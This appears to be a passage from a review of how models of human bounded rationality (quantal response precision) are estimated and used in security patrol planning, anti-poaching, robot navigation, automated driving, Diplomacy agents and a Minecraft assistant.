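In the Coast Guard's own evaluation, a team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Patrol records also showed that a regular weekly lull had disappeared. But any well-randomised schedule would have removed the lull, and at the same time crews received better guidance on how to patrol. To check λ, the Coast Guard would have needed records of many real attackers choosing between targets, because a year without an attack is compatible with every λ from 0.5 to 4.

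### Planning without λ, and a better model of attackers

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) proposed MATCH, a method that does not use λ. It plans for an attacker who picks the best target but limits the damage if the attacker picks another one. In the version they tested, if an attacker gives up 1 point by choosing a worse target, the defender loses at most 1 point more than planned.

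Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response in 100 new games with eight targets. MATCH did significantly better in 42 and quantal response in 6. The quantal response model used a λ of 0.75 from earlier work, so they refitted λ separately in 15 of the games where MATCH had done better. The new estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, although a point was worth 15 cents in every game. MATCH was still significantly better than the refitted model in eight of the 15 games and never significantly worse. The quantal response predictions failed a statistical test in all 15.

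Quantal response had done badly in these games, so λ may vary less in others. The effect of a wrong λ also differed a lot between games. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.48 hardly changed the patrols in one game, while lowering it to 0.43 in another changed them almost six times as much.

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Monotonic Maximin*, likewise looked for a defence that is not tied to one model of the attacker. But a bad model can also be replaced with a better one. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noisy choice and dropped the assumption that attackers calculate expected payoffs. In their model, attackers give each target a score:

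$$\text{score}=w_1\times\text{chance of a guard}+w_2\times\text{reward}+w_3\times\text{penalty}$$

The probability of attacking a target is proportional to the exponential of its score. With weights learned from 33 people, the predictions passed a statistical test in 51% of 100 games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. The last column of the table shows how much extra reward offsets a 10-point rise in the chance of meeting a guard.

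| Players | Guard weight | Reward weight | Penalty weight | Extra reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

These weights are not stable either. All three are larger in the second and third rows. Because λ is fixed at 1 in this model, higher precision appears as larger weights. The trade-off between guards and reward changes less than the weights do. The experts were current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. In an ordinary quantal response model, their λ was 0.91 and the online workers' was 0.77. Given two targets, one worth 1 point more than the other, the experts would choose the better one 71% of the time and the online workers 68%.

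Patrols based on the scores did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 games against online workers, and significantly worse in one. Against the experts, patrols that used the workers' weights did significantly better in 6 games and worse in 3. In the games with 24 targets, they did better in 8 and worse in 3 with the same weights, and better in 11 and worse in 1 after Nguyen and colleagues refitted the weights to such games. The old weights were therefore still useful with new people and larger games, but refitting helped. When MATCH also used the scores and had a tuned limit on losses, it did significantly worse in only 5 games against the workers, and better in 3. Knowing what attackers pay attention to seems to have mattered more than whether the planner used a noise model or a limit on losses.

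### Attackers who come back

Most of these experiments treated each attack as a separate game, but poachers return to the same park. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had people play poachers in a simulated park with 25 areas and nine rangers. The same people played five rounds over about two weeks. The first patrols followed a worst-case plan that used no behavioural data. Kar and colleagues refitted their models after every round and changed the patrols accordingly.

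The first refit went badly wrong. In the refitted weighted-score model, players were attracted to rangers, and the best response to such players is a fixed patrol that always leaves the same 16 areas unguarded. Kar and colleagues corrected this by adding a curve for how people perceive probabilities. Even so, the corrected model scored −5.26 in the second round at one park, while the worst-case plan scored −0.18. At another park, the corrected model took all five rounds to make up its early losses.

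More players would not have solved the problem, because players had seen only a narrow range of ranger coverage in the first patrols, and their choices revealed little about how they would react to other levels. The players also seemed to learn. After a successful attack, 75% chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. Some of this gap may reflect lasting differences between players, since those who prefer lightly guarded areas succeed more often and may keep that preference.

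Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, raises the predicted appeal of areas similar to those where attacks succeeded and lowers it for areas similar to those where they failed. It makes smaller adjustments in early rounds, when players have seen few kinds of patrol. In the second round, SHARP scored −0.10 in the park where the other model had scored −5.26. SHARP's score was only slightly better than the worst-case plan's, so its main benefit at that stage was avoiding a large loss. It did better than the other models over all five rounds and in all four parks.

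PAWS, a system for planning real anti-poaching patrols, began with behavioural models of this kind. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes its later move to machine learning and an eight-month field test in which rangers visited 27 areas with high or low predicted risk. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports tests in two more national parks. Unlike the Coast Guard, the rangers could compare predictions with signs of real offenders. But these tests were about where poaching happens and did not measure how precisely poachers choose. In *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe question whether wildlife protection offers enough data for accurate behavioural models.

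Researchers still carry precision estimates from one setting to another. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) applies quantal response to computer network defence, using precision values from experiments on physical security. In its simulations, a defender who assumed logit noise did modestly better than one who assumed perfect rationality, even when the attacker's errors had a different distribution. Errors in the model matter mainly when they change which of several almost equally attractive targets the attacker picks, much as in the example of the terminal and the pier.

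### Robots that re-estimate precision

A robot that shares a room with someone can observe far more of that person's choices than the Coast Guard can observe of an attacker's. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses these observations to update β while a person walks. The robot, a small quadcopter, predicts people's movements by assuming that they take short routes to known destinations. Someone who steps around spilled coffee that the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly but looks irrational under that assumption. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains the person's movements, and call it "model confidence".

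After every step, the robot updates the probability b of each possible β by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(\text{step}\mid\beta)\;b_{\text{old}}(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(\text{step}\mid\beta')\;b_{\text{old}}(\beta')}$$

Suppose β is either 5 or 0.5, and a person can step straight ahead, left or right. A sideways step makes the route 1 metre longer. The probability of a step to the left is 0.7% if β is 5 and 27% if it is 0.5. The person has been walking straight, so the robot assigns a 99% probability to β being 5. The person then steps left twice.

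| | Probability that β is 5 | Next step straight | Next step left | Next step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the steps | 99% | 98% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| After one step left | 71% | 83% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| After two steps left | 6% | 48% | 26% | 26% |

Fisac and colleagues' robot rejects any path with a collision probability above 1%. At first, it can fly close beside the person. After the person takes one unexpected step, the space on both sides becomes too risky, and the region the robot must avoid grows the further ahead it predicts. The robot then has to wait or take a longer route. It also keeps its distance on the right, although the person went left, because a low β shows that the model is failing but doesn't show where the person is going.

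The robot somewhat underestimates collision risk because it takes the risk at the most dangerous moment on a path as the risk of the whole path. If the risk were 0.9% at each of ten moments and these risks were independent, the total would be 8.6%. In reality the risks are correlated and the robot keeps replanning, so the error should be smaller.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a quadcopter flying among them. They compared a robot that updated β with robots that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When the robots knew the person's goal and there was no spill, all three were similarly safe and fast. When there was a spill the robots could not see, the updating robot generally kept further away from people and still arrived sooner than the other two. When people walked to a goal the robots did not know about, the updating robot kept a similar distance and was several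 seconds faster. A low β makes a robot cautious and slow, but the updating robot is not cautious all the time. Because the walks were recordings, nobody could react to the quadcopter.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to people who do react. Their robot infers the person's rationality together with how the person and the robot influence each other. In tests with real traffic data, it was less cautious than traditional safety methods. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration to speed up this kind of inference.

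### Drivers with a level and a precision

A driver who does not slow down for a merging car may not have expected it to merge, or may have reacted badly. The first explanation concerns the driver's level and the second their precision. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) describes an automated car that keeps probabilities for both and updates them as it interacts with the driver. Such a car could learn more by edging towards the lane and watching the driver's response than by keeping a constant distance.

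Data from real traffic give only limited support for level-k models. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compared models on about 4,000 road users and 44,000 decisions at a busy intersection. A Nash equilibrium model with noisy choices fitted better than level-k models with noise, and the models' performance depended on the situation.

Level-0 behaviour is also hard to define for drivers. Many models assume that a level-0 driver only avoids obstacles, but *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) questions why experienced drivers would do no more than that, and uses richer rules. Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, let simulated drivers choose a new level as the traffic changes. In a highway merging scenario, this produced more realistic results than fixed levels. This is consistent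 with the frequent switching among the students in Valencia.

### A spread of precisions in Diplomacy

An agent can also plan for many precisions at once. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) does this for a board game in which players move armies simultaneously, here without talking to each other. The agent starts from a model of how humans usually play, and the probability of a move is

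$$P(\text{move})\;\propto\;P_{\text{human}}(\text{move})\times e^{\text{value}/\lambda}$$

λ has the opposite meaning here, because a large λ keeps play close to the human model and a small one favours the most valuable move. Precision corresponds to 1/λ. Earlier agents used one λ, while the new ones draw it from a distribution, which improved their performance.

Suppose humans usually play two moves equally often, and one is worth 3 less than the other. With a λ of 0.6, the worse move has a probability of 0.7%. If λ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, its average is still 0.6, but the worse move's probability rises to 2.4%. The agent is therefore better prepared for large mistakes, which were also more common in the Vienna experiment than the logit rule predicts.

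In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two of these agents scored higher on average than every human who played more than two games. This shows that the whole system plays well against people, but not that the assumed spread matches how human precision varies.

### An assistant with a learned model of people

*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told which of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person has. During training, it worked with a learned model of human behaviour. The assistant uses a neural network to predict what the person will do and what they want, and plans its own actions accordingly. In a test with real people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

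With this approach, developers did not have to choose a single precision for every decision. However, the learned model can reflect habits specific to Minecraft players, and success at building in Minecraft is weak evidence of how the assistant would do in an office or a hospital.

### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Data needed | When the context changes | Evidence with people |
|---|---|---|---|
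| One fitted constant | A few hundred choices, or only expert judgement | Stays wrong until someone refits it | Online games and real patrols, but no data on real attackers |
| Online estimation | A model of likely goals and frequent observations | Adapts after the first surprises | Recorded walks and traffic |
| A distribution | Enough data to choose a plausible spread | Tolerates changes within the spread | A Diplomacy tournament |
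| A learned behaviour model | Many choices from the same setting | May fail without warning | A building task and anti-poaching field tests |

No experiment has compared all four on one task, so the table cannot show which is best. Calculating the precision from each comparison or from a game's complexity is a middle option between using a constant and using a learned model.

How often a system observes people's actions largely determines which approaches it can use. Fisac and colleagues' motion-capture system recorded a person's position about 235 times a second, so it could correct a wrong β within a few steps. A system with such frequent feedback can start with a wide distribution over β and narrow it as observations arrive, as long as it can widen it again when the person does something unexpected. PROTECT had no observed attacks to learn from, and a large error could have had serious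 consequences before anyone noticed. For a system like that, a plan that works reasonably well across a wide range of λ, or one that doesn't use λ, is safer than a precise estimate from another setting.
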